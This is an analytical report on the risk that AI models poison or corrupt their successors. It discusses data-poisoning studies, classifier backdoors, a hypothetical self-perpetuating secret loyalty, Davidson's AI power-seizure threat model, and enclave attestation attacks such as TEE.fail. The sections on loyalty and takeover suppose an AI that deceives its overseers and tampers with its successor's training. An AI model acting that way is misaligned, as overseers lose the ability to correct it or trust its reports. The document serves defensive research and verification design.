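- **Producing and filtering training data.** Models write example answers for a new model to imitate, label other examples, and discard those that look harmful or useless.
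- **Grading.** Models score a new model's answers during training, and the scores determine how its weights change.
- **Auditing.** Models question the finished model and judge its replies, as the automated auditor Petri does.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out, so developers use models instead. But this concentrates trust. The PWB group could expose Thompson's compiler with `nm` because it was a separate program that he had left alone. A developer that uses one model for all four jobs lacks that independent check, as if its compiler and disassembler had the same origin.

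### How much of the work models do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Claude also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this kind of review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers still review code, but Anthropic says they have become a bottleneck because there is so much more of it.

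Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives a vaguer figure, attributing a "large majority" of merged code to Claude, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

These are the developer's own figures, and some of them are uncertain. Anthropic admits that lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude's help, but Anthropic thinks the true gain was smaller. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, doubts that such polls can be made reliable. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

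Models supply some of the figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and said its own models had made the ratings. A Claude judge also decided which coding sessions counted as successes in the June report. There is no sign that Claude rated anything dishonestly, but an outsider who wants to know how much influence a model has over its successor currently relies partly on that model's estimate.

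Outside auditors also face a timing problem. Developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An auditor who waits for the release may be examining a model that has already helped to build the next one.

### Learning to like owls from a list of numbers

People or other models can check AI-written training data and remove whatever looks suspicious, but this may not stop the data from passing on traits of the model that wrote it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues trained a "student" model on strings of numbers produced by a "teacher" model that liked owls, and the student came to like owls too. Such traits could pass even when the data had been filtered. The numbers had no meaningful connection with owls, so a filter looking for remarks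 about owls would find nothing to remove.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Phantom Transfer* that the effect fell almost to zero when the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o and the student was one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The usual explanation is that in earlier cases the teacher and student had started from the same weights. Each weight takes part in many different calculations, so a student that adjusts its weights to imitate the teacher's numbers also becomes more like the teacher in other respects. If the student starts from different weights, the same adjustments don't produce this wider resemblance.

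This suggested the simple defence of having one family of models write the training data for another. Draganov and colleagues then found a version of the effect that crosses between families.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues tested whether the owl effect could occur with more realistic training data. They had a teacher model briefly answer the requests in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday requests. They also told the teacher to feel warmly towards a target (Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom).

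Next they removed answers that hinted at the target. One filter searched for about a hundred patterns of words connected with the target, such as "Parliament" for the UK. Another AI model then rated each remaining answer three times for favourable sentiment, and the team threw out every answer that scored above zero even once. The surviving answers were bland, and one of the pro-UK examples simply explains an API as "A software intermediary."

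Students trained on this data still picked up the preference. The team asked each student 50 variations on "Name your favourite …" and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on the same kind of data from an unprompted teacher almost never named it. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after training on text from Google's Gemma-3.

| Target | With a random tenth of the data removed | After filtering by a model that knew the attack | After another model paraphrased every answer |
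|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The first column of results shows the effect of removing examples at random, which is not a defence and serves as the comparison. For the second column, the team gave the filtering model a full description of the attack, including the target and the teacher. It still flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples for every target. The team also showed that their defences could work against other attacks. When told about several older attacks, the same kind of filter caught every poisoned example.

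In all, the team tried eleven defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. They call the reductions from even the best defences marginal, which is fair for three of the targets, but paraphrasing removed most of the preference for Stalin. The strength of the effect varied widely between students. Qwen3 named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma-4 named them 6% and 38% of the time.

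The effect in this experiment depended on the share of the data that was poisoned and hardly at all on the number of examples, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. An outsider who slips a few documents into an enormous dataset would therefore get little from this method, while a model that writes most of its successor's example answers would be much better placed to use it. The successor's size also matters, because among three Gemma-3 students, the larger ones tended to be more susceptible.

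Nobody knows what in the text carries the preference, so a defender doesn't know what to filter out. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from their early training, so a phrase faintly linked with Britain in one model is also linked with it in others. This fits the finding that open-ended requests, which leave more room for phrasing, passed on the preference better than requests with one right answer. It fits less well with another result, which the team finds confusing. When they produced the answers by adjusting the teacher's internal activity, the text openly praised the target but mostly passed on the preference less effectively.

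A model that names Reagan as its favourite president has a preference, which is much less than a loyalty because the model has not learned to advance anyone's interests, let alone to hide that it does so. The plain version of the attack was also easy to notice afterwards by questioning the trained models directly. A judge model flagged something suspicious in every case, though it did the same for the clean model 30% of the time. Audits with Petri barely distinguished the trained models from the clean one. In another version, the team trained models to favour Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. This version survived the filters too, and direct questioning was much worse at exposing it.

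### Mixing in clean data

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes cases in which adding clean data to poisoned training data strengthened the poison's effect. A small language model trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under a particular prompt, hardly more than before training. When a fifth of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate under that prompt rose to 15.7%, while under an ordinary prompt it stayed at about 4.5%. Clean examples plausibly teach the model in which situations *not* to misbehave, which sharpens the contrast between those situations and the others.

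The clean and poisoned examples were part of the same training, so this doesn't show that a hidden behaviour would survive a later round of honest training. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides better evidence. Hubinger and colleagues gave models a deceptive behaviour with a trigger and found that it persisted through standard safety training, though the researchers, not an earlier model, had planted it.

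### Backdoors in the models that do the checking

A loyal model would be harder to catch if the models that check its work were also corrupt. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied how to corrupt one kind of checker, the classifiers that screen a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. They found that 32 poisoned examples were enough to install a backdoor, and that the number needed did not grow with the size of the training set. The backdoor tended to make the classifier easier to fool in other ways, which testers might notice, but the effect could be too small to detect.

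This result is worse for defenders than Phantom Transfer in one respect, because an attacker needs only a handful of examples rather than a large share of the data. The attack is also simpler, since the backdoor has to make a classifier miss certain content, whereas a loyalty has to guide a model's behaviour in many situations. Bowers and colleagues didn't test models that filter training data, but a filter that ignored marked examples would give an attacker a convenient way to get poisoned data into a successor's training set.

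### What a self-perpetuating loyalty would need

A self-perpetuating loyalty is a secret loyalty that leads a model to give its successors the same loyalty, including the tendency to pass it on. It would be the full counterpart of Thompson's attack.

In *Is a Self-Iterating AGI Vulnerable to Thompson-style Trojans?*, the blogger cowtrix compares compiling a program to training an AI. Each process takes in symbols and produces something that can process the next set of symbols. A compiler takes in source code and produces an executable. For an AI, the symbols might be training data and the network's design, and the product is a trained model. The post imagines a powerful AI that designs its own next version while an overseer supervises. The overseer asks which futures the AI values, gets an alarming answer, and orders a correction. The AI can change the next version's values, or it can teach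 the next version to give a better answer and to pass the deception on. The overseer hears the right answer from then on in both cases.

According to the post, the overseer would have no real way of knowing which had happened. That follows only if the overseer has no way to check besides asking questions. Thompson's compiler also looked clean to people who read its source, but Wheeler's method would still have exposed the backdoor. An overseer who kept the training data, or had someone else train the next version, would have more evidence.

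A loyalty would have to get through several steps to perpetuate itself, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Models do much of the work of building their successors | Yes, by developers' own accounts |
| A model can carry a secret loyalty | Lamerton and Roger trained small models with narrow ones |
| A trait can pass through data that looks innocent | Draganov and colleagues showed this for simple preferences |
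| A hidden behaviour can survive safety training | Hubinger and colleagues showed this for behaviours they had planted |
| The model recognises its successor's training and tampers with it on its own initiative | Conjecture |
| The successor also acquires the tendency to pass the loyalty on | Conjecture |
| The whole chain escapes every other check, generation after generation | Conjecture |

Recognising the successor may be the easiest of the unproven steps. Thompson's code had to match three exact lines, whereas a model working inside an AI company can read the surrounding files and has often been told what the job is for. A simple preference may not need this step, because in the owl experiment the trait passed to the student through the numbers without anyone intending it. But a loyalty that lies dormant until a trigger appears may leave little trace in ordinary text, and then the model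 would have to act deliberately to pass it on. The developer could test for this by staging a fake training job and watching whether the model interferes, but the test works only if the model can't tell that the job is fake.

These experiments offer the least support for the step from one successor to a whole line of them. In Phantom Transfer, the researchers told the teacher what to favour, and they didn't test whether its students would pass the preference to students of their own. Even if a loyalty had a 90% chance of passing intact from each model to the next, it would have only about a 35% chance of lasting ten generations. Thompson's backdoor didn't fade like this because it inserted an exact copy of itself each time. A very capable model might avoid the problem by testing its successor for the loyalty and repairing it where necessary, but the extra tampering would create more evidence.

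With compilers, defenders can also make use of self-copying. The CakeML compiler has a proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code specifies. CakeML can compile itself, so the proof also covers the compiler it produces, the compiler that one produces, and so on for any number of generations. Nobody can yet do this for AI models, because nobody has precisely defined what it would mean for one model to train another honestly.

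### Davidson's threat model

Tom Davidson describes how a self-perpetuating loyalty could lead to disaster in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). In his scenario, a foreign power, an employee or a misaligned AI poisons the training data of an AI company's model to make it loyal to a particular person. AI then takes over almost all of the company's research and development, and the loyal model tampers with that work so that later models share its loyalty. Eventually every superintelligent system the company has built serves the same person, and those systems seize power.

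In a second version, a password activates the loyalty. An insider puts the password into the company's code or into the standing instructions its models receive. Each copy of the model that reads the password passes it to the copies it works with, and once most copies have it, they tamper with the next model. This helps the attacker because the loyalty can stay dormant throughout the audits and become active only inside the company.

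Davidson calls the piece a rough research note and gives several reasons to doubt it. He thinks these attacks could be catastrophic only with AI much more capable than today's, at about the level of a human expert in AI research. He also wrote in January 2026 that existing black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's audits for a narrow loyalty failed a few months later, but Davidson worries most about broad loyalties, which may show up more often.

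His best reason for doubt is that attackers may have a simpler method. He suspects that leading companies audit their models but don't reliably stop someone from replacing a widely used model with another version. If so, a person with the right access could train a loyal copy, skip the audit, and deploy it in place of the original. Better security against swapping would make data poisoning relatively more attractive.

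Davidson recommends that companies prevent such swaps, audit every model using its weights as well as its answers, and keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. He thinks they will more likely than not have done all this by the time the danger is serious, because AI will have sped up the engineering. This is reasonable if the AI doing the engineering is honest. But if a loyal model builds the system that records the training data, the record is no more trustworthy than the model. Companies would do better to build that system before they have a model capable of corrupting it.

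### What Anthropic's risk reports cover

Anthropic treats a model's influence on its successors as a risk in its own right. Its 2026 risk reports examine several pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. METR (2026), which reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, lists eight of them. In two of these, a model could plant backdoors in code to help future misaligned models or poison those models' training data. Anthropic assesses both pathways in its February risk report and again in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview. In the February report, it also discusses what limits the spread of misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

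These pathways mostly concern a model that develops bad aims by accident, but a model would act in much the same way if somebody had deliberately given it those aims. Anthropic is less confident about the deliberate case. In a February passage that NDTV (2026) quoted, the company said it expects backdoors from intentional data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

Anthropic's August report rates the overall risk from misaligned models as low. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that much of the argument depends on the claim that current models are bad at acting covertly. In tests, they struggle to hide what they are doing or to reason without leaving a readable trace. Anthropic concedes that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

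Zvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but objects to some of the evidence. A model that was good at hiding its abilities could also hide them in tests, particularly if it could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic relies partly on its monitoring, but Zvi replies that the company recently overlooked 141,006 cases in which a model under evaluation had unintended access to the internet, and found them only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The objection is a good one, although that review of stored records did find the cases. A loyal model would have to keep its tampering out of those records or make it look innocent to everyone who read them later.

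According to Zvi's account, the August report describes a model, called only Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best released model and that the company intends to keep for internal use. Outsiders can't query such a model even in a black-box audit, yet it can work on its successors. The report also includes an official review by Claude, which raised one of the same concerns as Zvi. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but a review by Claude is not an independent check on a report about Claude. A trust with the power to request an outside review of the report had not done so.

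### A model from another developer

Diverse double-compiling checks a suspect compiler with an unrelated one. The nearest equivalent for AI models is to have another company's model read the suspect model's code, filter the data it wrote and grade its successor. An attacker would then have to corrupt both models in compatible ways. How much this helps depends on how different the two models are, and researchers have measured one aspect of this, how much models' mistakes overlap.

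*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, on average over all pairs of 71 models. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, models that were both wrong picked the same answer 42% of the time, against about 13% for random choice.

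Suppose a model and its checker each get 20% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong on 4% of questions. If they picked wrong answers at random, they would give the same wrong answer on 1.3% of all questions. At the measured agreement rate of 60%, they would do so on 2.4%. The checker would approve each of those mistakes. The real figure is probably higher, because a question hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

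When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or were built on the same base model. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

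Some of this agreement may be harmless. Certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, and a few questions may have errors in their answer keys, so random choice is a low bar. Goel and colleagues used a stricter measure, which subtracts the agreement that two independent models would reach given their accuracy:

`κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)`

A score of zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, and one means complete agreement. The measure uses the probabilities a model gives to each answer, so two models that narrowly favor different answers still count as similar. By this measure too, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

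Goel and colleagues also found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model made by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% against 41%. The bias also extended to similar models from outside a judge's own family.

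Shared training data is a likely cause. Developers draw on much of the same public text, so their models can absorb the same errors and associations. Many also train on text written by other companies' models, which makes one model partly derived from another. A tester who picks two models from different developers may therefore still have picked two that are not independent.

Wheeler's reply, that shared honest mistakes don't imply shared sabotage, also applies here. Kim and Goel measured mistakes on exam questions, and two models can fail the same chemistry problem without being loyal to the same politician. But an attacker could also use shared data to compromise both models. Poisoned text planted on the public web may reach several developers at once, and Phantom Transfer shows that text from one company's model can shift the preferences of another's. This would be a common-cause failure,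 and the attacker would not need access to either company.

An honest and unrelated checker can also fail because it isn't good enough. Comparing two files in Wheeler's test requires no judgement, but a second AI model has to notice that something is wrong. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, an OpenAI model filtered text from a Google model. The filter was presumably honest and had a full description of the attack, but it still passed more than 94% of the poisoned examples.

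A closer imitation of Wheeler's test would use the second model to redo the work instead of reading it. Another company's model would write and grade the training data from the same instructions, and the developer would train a second successor on the result. Auditors would then compare how the two successors behave towards each plausible principal. The successors would differ in many innocent ways, so the comparison could not be exact. But if only one of them strongly favoured a particular politician, that would be hard to explain as an innocent difference. The test would cost about as much as training the model twice.

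Wheeler's advice to use an old compiler also applies to AI models. An auditor could use an AI model saved before the suspect model existed, so the suspect model cannot have influenced it. Older models are generally weaker, and weaker models share fewer mistakes with the best ones. But weaker models are also less likely to identify what a more capable model has hidden, so the auditor has to accept a less capable checker to gain independence.

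## Hardware that attests which model is running

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a set of weights still doesn't know whether customers are talking to that model or to another one. Chip makers sell a feature called attestation that could expose a swap. The hardware signs a statement of what software or model it is running.

Attestation is part of a larger feature called a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave. This is an area of memory that the processor encrypts and closes off from every other program, including the operating system. Intel sells two versions for servers, SGX and TDX, and AMD sells one, SEV-SNP. Amazon offers Nitro Enclaves in its data centres, and NVIDIA's recent AI chips have similar protection.

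### Four steps, and whom each one trusts

The details differ between makers, but the process has four main steps:

1. **The key.** The maker builds a secret into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key. The maker also issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The outsider has to trust the maker, because, as Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains, the maker knows either the key or the secret behind it. A dishonest maker could sign false statements.
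2. **The fingerprint.** As the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. The weights usually arrive later, so that software has to hash them and add the result. The outsider trusts the designers of the chip and its built-in firmware, and the authors of the loading software.
3. **The signature.** The chip signs the hashes. The outsider trusts that nobody has got the key out of the chip.
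4. **The comparison.** The outsider checks the signature against the maker's certificate, then compares the hashes with published ones. The outsider trusts whoever published those, and whoever runs any online service that does the checking. NVIDIA itself runs the services that verify its chips' statements, supply the reference hashes and confirm that certificates are still valid.

A published hash of the loading software is useful only if people can read the software's source and rebuild it bit for bit. A hash of the weights only identifies a file. If an auditor has examined a file with the same hash, the audit applies to the running model, but the hash alone cannot reveal a secret loyalty. The attestation must also cover the model's standing instructions, because a controller could change the model's behaviour by editing them.

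A leading model needs many AI chips, which until recently was an obstacle to attestation. NVIDIA's H100 carries a built-in secret and signs its own statement, as ACM Queue describes. The newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Intel (2026) now offers a service that checks an Intel processor and several NVIDIA GPUs together.

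Outsiders know little about how the NVIDIA part works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the system is proprietary and detailed specifications are scarce, so it pieces the design together from fragments of information. An inspector who relies on the part is trusting a design that few independent researchers have been able to examine.

### An audit inside an enclave

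*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used enclaves to tie an audit result to the model that customers use. Developers don't want to hand over their weights, and auditors don't want developers to see the test questions and train for them. The auditor and the developer therefore each check the enclave's attestation, then encrypt their material and send it to the enclave. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a score, along with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the test software and the questions.

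When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks the model's hash and runs the model only if the hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a statement linking it to the model, the customer's prompt and the audit score.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They had to store each of its weights in four bits to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic replies, and compared the results with those from the same model at higher precision on an ordinary GPU.

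| Measure | In the enclave | On a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its prices give a ratio of about 48. The lower figure matches an ordinary processor with no enclave, and adding the enclave roughly doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

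The design also lets a developer audit a shrunken copy of a model and deploy the full one, with a statement that the copy came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues treat auditing the copy as a valid approximation of auditing the full model. That's reasonable if the developer is honest, but a dishonest developer could build a model that behaves well only in the audited form, as happened with the compiler backdoors.

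Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in their prototype is Amazon. Amazon also runs the data centre, so one company could defeat both the attestation and the physical security around it. They propose repeating each step on hardware from several makers and letting each party decide which result to believe. A false result would then require matching corruption in every system, as with Wheeler's second compiler. But they note that this makes secrets harder to protect, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights and the test questions. The developer therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse an arrangement that the auditor should want.

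Several makers may also be less independent than they look. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon are all American companies, and if the US government were the party being verified, it might be able to pressure all of them, which would be a common-cause failure. A developer that designs its own AI chips, as Google does, could be vouching for itself.

### Checking samples of the work

Running everything inside an enclave is slow, and a large model may not fit. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, found that training even a small image model entirely inside one took 31 times as long as normal. They propose AFTUNE, which runs the main job on ordinary GPUs and uses an enclave only to check samples of it afterwards. It is meant for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see.

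AFTUNE divides training into blocks on a grid, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. A block might cover four layers and eight steps, for example. The company saves the numbers that cross the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks, and an enclave on the company's premises recomputes them from the saved numbers. The customer learns only whether the results agree. The output of one block is the input of the next, so checking every block would check the whole run.

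This resembles the replay audits that Xia and colleagues designed, but the enclave replaces an auditor who might collude with the company. It also works for ordinary use of a model, where each reply counts as a single step.

Recording the evidence lengthened training by 11% to 28%, depending on block size, for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and by 18% to 36% for a Llama model with 8 billion. The Llama model needed 131 to 201 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. In one typical setting, training on those examples took 76 seconds and checking one block took 48 seconds. Many enclaves could check blocks at the same time, but most customers would probably check only a sample.

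How well sampling works depends on how the company cheats. In a calculation for the Llama model, checking 5% of the blocks would catch a company that skipped a quarter of the training steps 87% of the time. If the company poisoned a tenth of the data instead, checking 20% of the blocks at random would catch it only 36% of the time. Half as many checks would catch it 98% of the time if the customer checked only the blocks where data enters the model.

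A change is hardest to detect when a company alters the weights directly and confines the alteration to one block. Checking half of the blocks leaves a 50% chance of missing it, so a customer who fears a backdoor would have to check every block.

Jin and colleagues also had to allow for rounding differences between the enclave's processor and a GPU. For ordinary use of a model, they found that a common low-precision number format made this allowance large enough for the company to change answers and still pass the check. They recommend 32-bit numbers, which made the manipulations they tried clearly distinguishable from honest errors. They did not need 32-bit numbers for training, because the attacks they tried there changed the weights by far more than honest rounding did.

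AFTUNE reduces the work done in an enclave, but the customer still has to trust the enclave that does the checking. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised enclave would undermine the guarantees, and they leave such attacks out of their study.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes three parties in cloud computing: a cloud company that runs the chip, a chip maker that secures it, and a customer who controls the data. Enclaves are for customers who worry about a hacker, or a nosy employee of the cloud company, who has taken over the machine's software.

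An inspection reverses these roles. The developer under suspicion owns the machines, or at least has staff who can open them, while the outsider may never enter the building. The outsider's confidence depends on a signing key staying secret inside a machine the developer can open.

Designers of attestation schemes usually assume this problem does not arise. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large AI models, covers attackers with full control of the machine's software. It excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the wires to the memory or swapping one GPU for another, even though data-centre technicians routinely swap GPUs during maintenance.

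Attestation is still useful against people who lack this access. If a company had no such checks, an engineer could secretly replace its model from a desk. With attestation, the engineer would also have to defeat the hardware, perhaps by getting into the data centre with tools. This protects the company from its own staff, but it doesn't protect the public if the company itself secretly replaces the model.

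### TEE.fail and related attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company announced an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and watched the encrypted data pass (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

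The attack works because server chips encrypt the same value at the same place in memory the same way every time. If "yes" always becomes "q7" in one place, an observer can learn that "q7" means "yes" without being able to decrypt it. By building a dictionary of such pairs, the team recovered a signing key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date. With that key they could sign any statement, including a claim that unprotected software was running in an enclave.

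They then used this ability on dstack, a tool that developers use to run software in Intel's enclaves. They passed the checks by combining forged Intel statements with a genuine NVIDIA statement from a different computer, while running the GPU work without protection. One of the applications was a front end for a language model. A dishonest developer would want this kind of forgery in order to show a valid attestation for one model while running another.

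Forging one half of a statement signed by both Intel and NVIDIA was enough for the attack to succeed, so the team did not have to extract a key from the NVIDIA chip. The two signatures therefore did not provide two separate checks. An attacker would have to defeat every system if the whole audit were repeated on each maker's hardware.

TEE.fail followed two similar attacks from earlier that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, and researchers have since described others that need no physical access.

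| Attack | Needs physical access? | Cost of equipment | Hardware affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Yes | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with an older type of memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Yes | About $1,000 | Intel SGX, with an older type of memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Yes | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current memory |
| BadFuse (2026) | No | None | AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP |
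| Fabricked (2026) | No | None | AMD SEV-SNP |

The equipment costs for the first two come from The Hacker News (2025). None of these sums would deter a developer that spends billions on computing. Some of the attacks need physical access, which would be hard for an outsider to get, but the machine's owner already has it.

### How the makers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected chips as the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6, and repeats that Intel does not promise protection against such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no fix.

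Schneier on Security objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to address. Intel and AMD have a fair defence, because they had published years earlier that their products don't cover physical attacks, and a cloud customer can choose a company that guards its data centres. But the exclusion matters a great deal to an inspector, because the suspect ordinarily has access to the hardware.

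Intel says an optional mode on its newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and it advises people who rely on attestation to find out how well the owner guards the machine. AMD made one exception to its policy. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it released fixes from December 2025 for a different physical attack that it also considered out of scope, which might have let an intruder run code on the chip's security processor.

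TEE.fail still has no fix. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption of current chips through an update. Older consumer chips used a less predictable encryption method, but makers dropped it so that enclaves could grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future, and as of 2026 Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic to wait for better hardware.

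Two attacks from 2026 weaken the makers' defence because they require only control of the machine's software, and the makers do promise to withstand attacks of that kind. Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. AMD had designed each chip's signing key to change with every security update, so that an attacker who broke an old version could not sign for a newer one. The root secret yields the keys for all versions, which lets a vulnerable machine pass as a fully updated one. An inspector could refuse this generation of chips. The other attack, Fabricked, also lets the machine's operator read protected memory and forge attestations, and Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time.

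### Proving where the machine is

Since the owner can defeat the hardware's protections, some researchers now try to prove who the owner is. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, uses each processor's unique identity number. An organisation signs a certificate for every processor in its guarded building, and an outsider compares the number in the certificate with the one in the attestation. This adds about five milliseconds. It defeats someone who has stolen a key from a machine elsewhere, because that key is tied to a different number. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips.

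Sakurai assumes that the organisation is honest and that attackers can't access its machines. If the organisation is the developer under inspection, the certificate only confirms that the developer has access to the machines.

The idea would be more useful if a neutral body housed the machines and signed the certificates. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the obvious cloud companies to rent from, but they all develop AI models themselves. Alternatively, the machines could stay where they are, with seals, cameras and visits to show that nobody has opened them, as nuclear inspectors do with equipment on another state's territory.

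### Mathematical proofs of a correct run

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets people verify which model produced an answer without trusting the chip that ran it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, the developer supplies a proof that the committed weights, given this prompt, produce this answer. Anyone can check the proof on a computer they choose, and they learn nothing else about the weights. It doesn't matter who made the developer's chips or who has opened the case, because a machine that computes something else can't feasibly produce a valid proof.

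It may seem odd that checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds pointed out that a checker can pick a random list of numbers, *r*, and test whether

`A(Br) = Cr`

The two sides always agree if the claim is true. If *C* is wrong anywhere, they will almost certainly differ, as long as the checker draws *r* from a large range and keeps it secret until the developer has committed to *C*. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids the standard way takes a billion small multiplications, while this test takes three million. In Freivalds' test, the checker sees all three grids. Zero-knowledge systems apply related random tests to an entire calculation and add cryptography to keep the weights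 secret.

Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. Jin and colleagues report that the best existing systems for language models take thousands of times as much computation as running the model. For a model with 13 billion weights, the overhead can reach 15 minutes per token, so a 100-token reply could take about 25 hours. Because proving every answer would take too long, a developer could instead commit to all its answers and prove a few that an inspector picks afterwards. Leading models are probably much larger than this one, so each proof would take even longer.

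Even with a perfect proof, the inspector has to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, though an independent team could rewrite that program from the published method. Proof systems also tend to work with whole numbers, so the developer first has to convert the model into a rounded form. An inspector should audit the rounded model in case it behaves differently from the original.

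A proof of this kind is also valid when a corrupt model runs correctly. If the committed weights contain a secret loyalty, the developer can prove that those weights produced every disloyal answer. The commitment does stop the developer from switching models after an audit, so the proof offers as much assurance against a secret loyalty as the audit of the weights did.

A developer could supply a proof or an attestation for every conversation with its public chatbot and still use a different model, on machines it never declared, to help build the chatbot's successor. Neither would reveal the second model, because a proof covers only the answers that come with it and an attestation covers only the machine that signed it.

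## Nuclear inspections with equipment neither side trusts

An outsider who relies on attestation has to trust the company that made the chip. Two rival governments checking each other's nuclear weapons can't trust a supplier in this way, because either of them might be able to corrupt almost any supplier. Researchers have been trying since the late 1980s to build a measuring instrument that both sides could trust.

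Past treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed weapons, and inspectors can check those limits by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered stored warheads would need a way to confirm that the object inside a sealed container is a real warhead. Otherwise a state could hand over dummies for dismantling and keep the real ones.

Warheads contain radioactive material, so a radiation detector can recognise them. But a full measurement would also reveal the amount and arrangement of the plutonium or uranium inside, and nuclear states guard that information closely. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a closed system that takes the measurement, analyses it and displays only "pass" or "fail".

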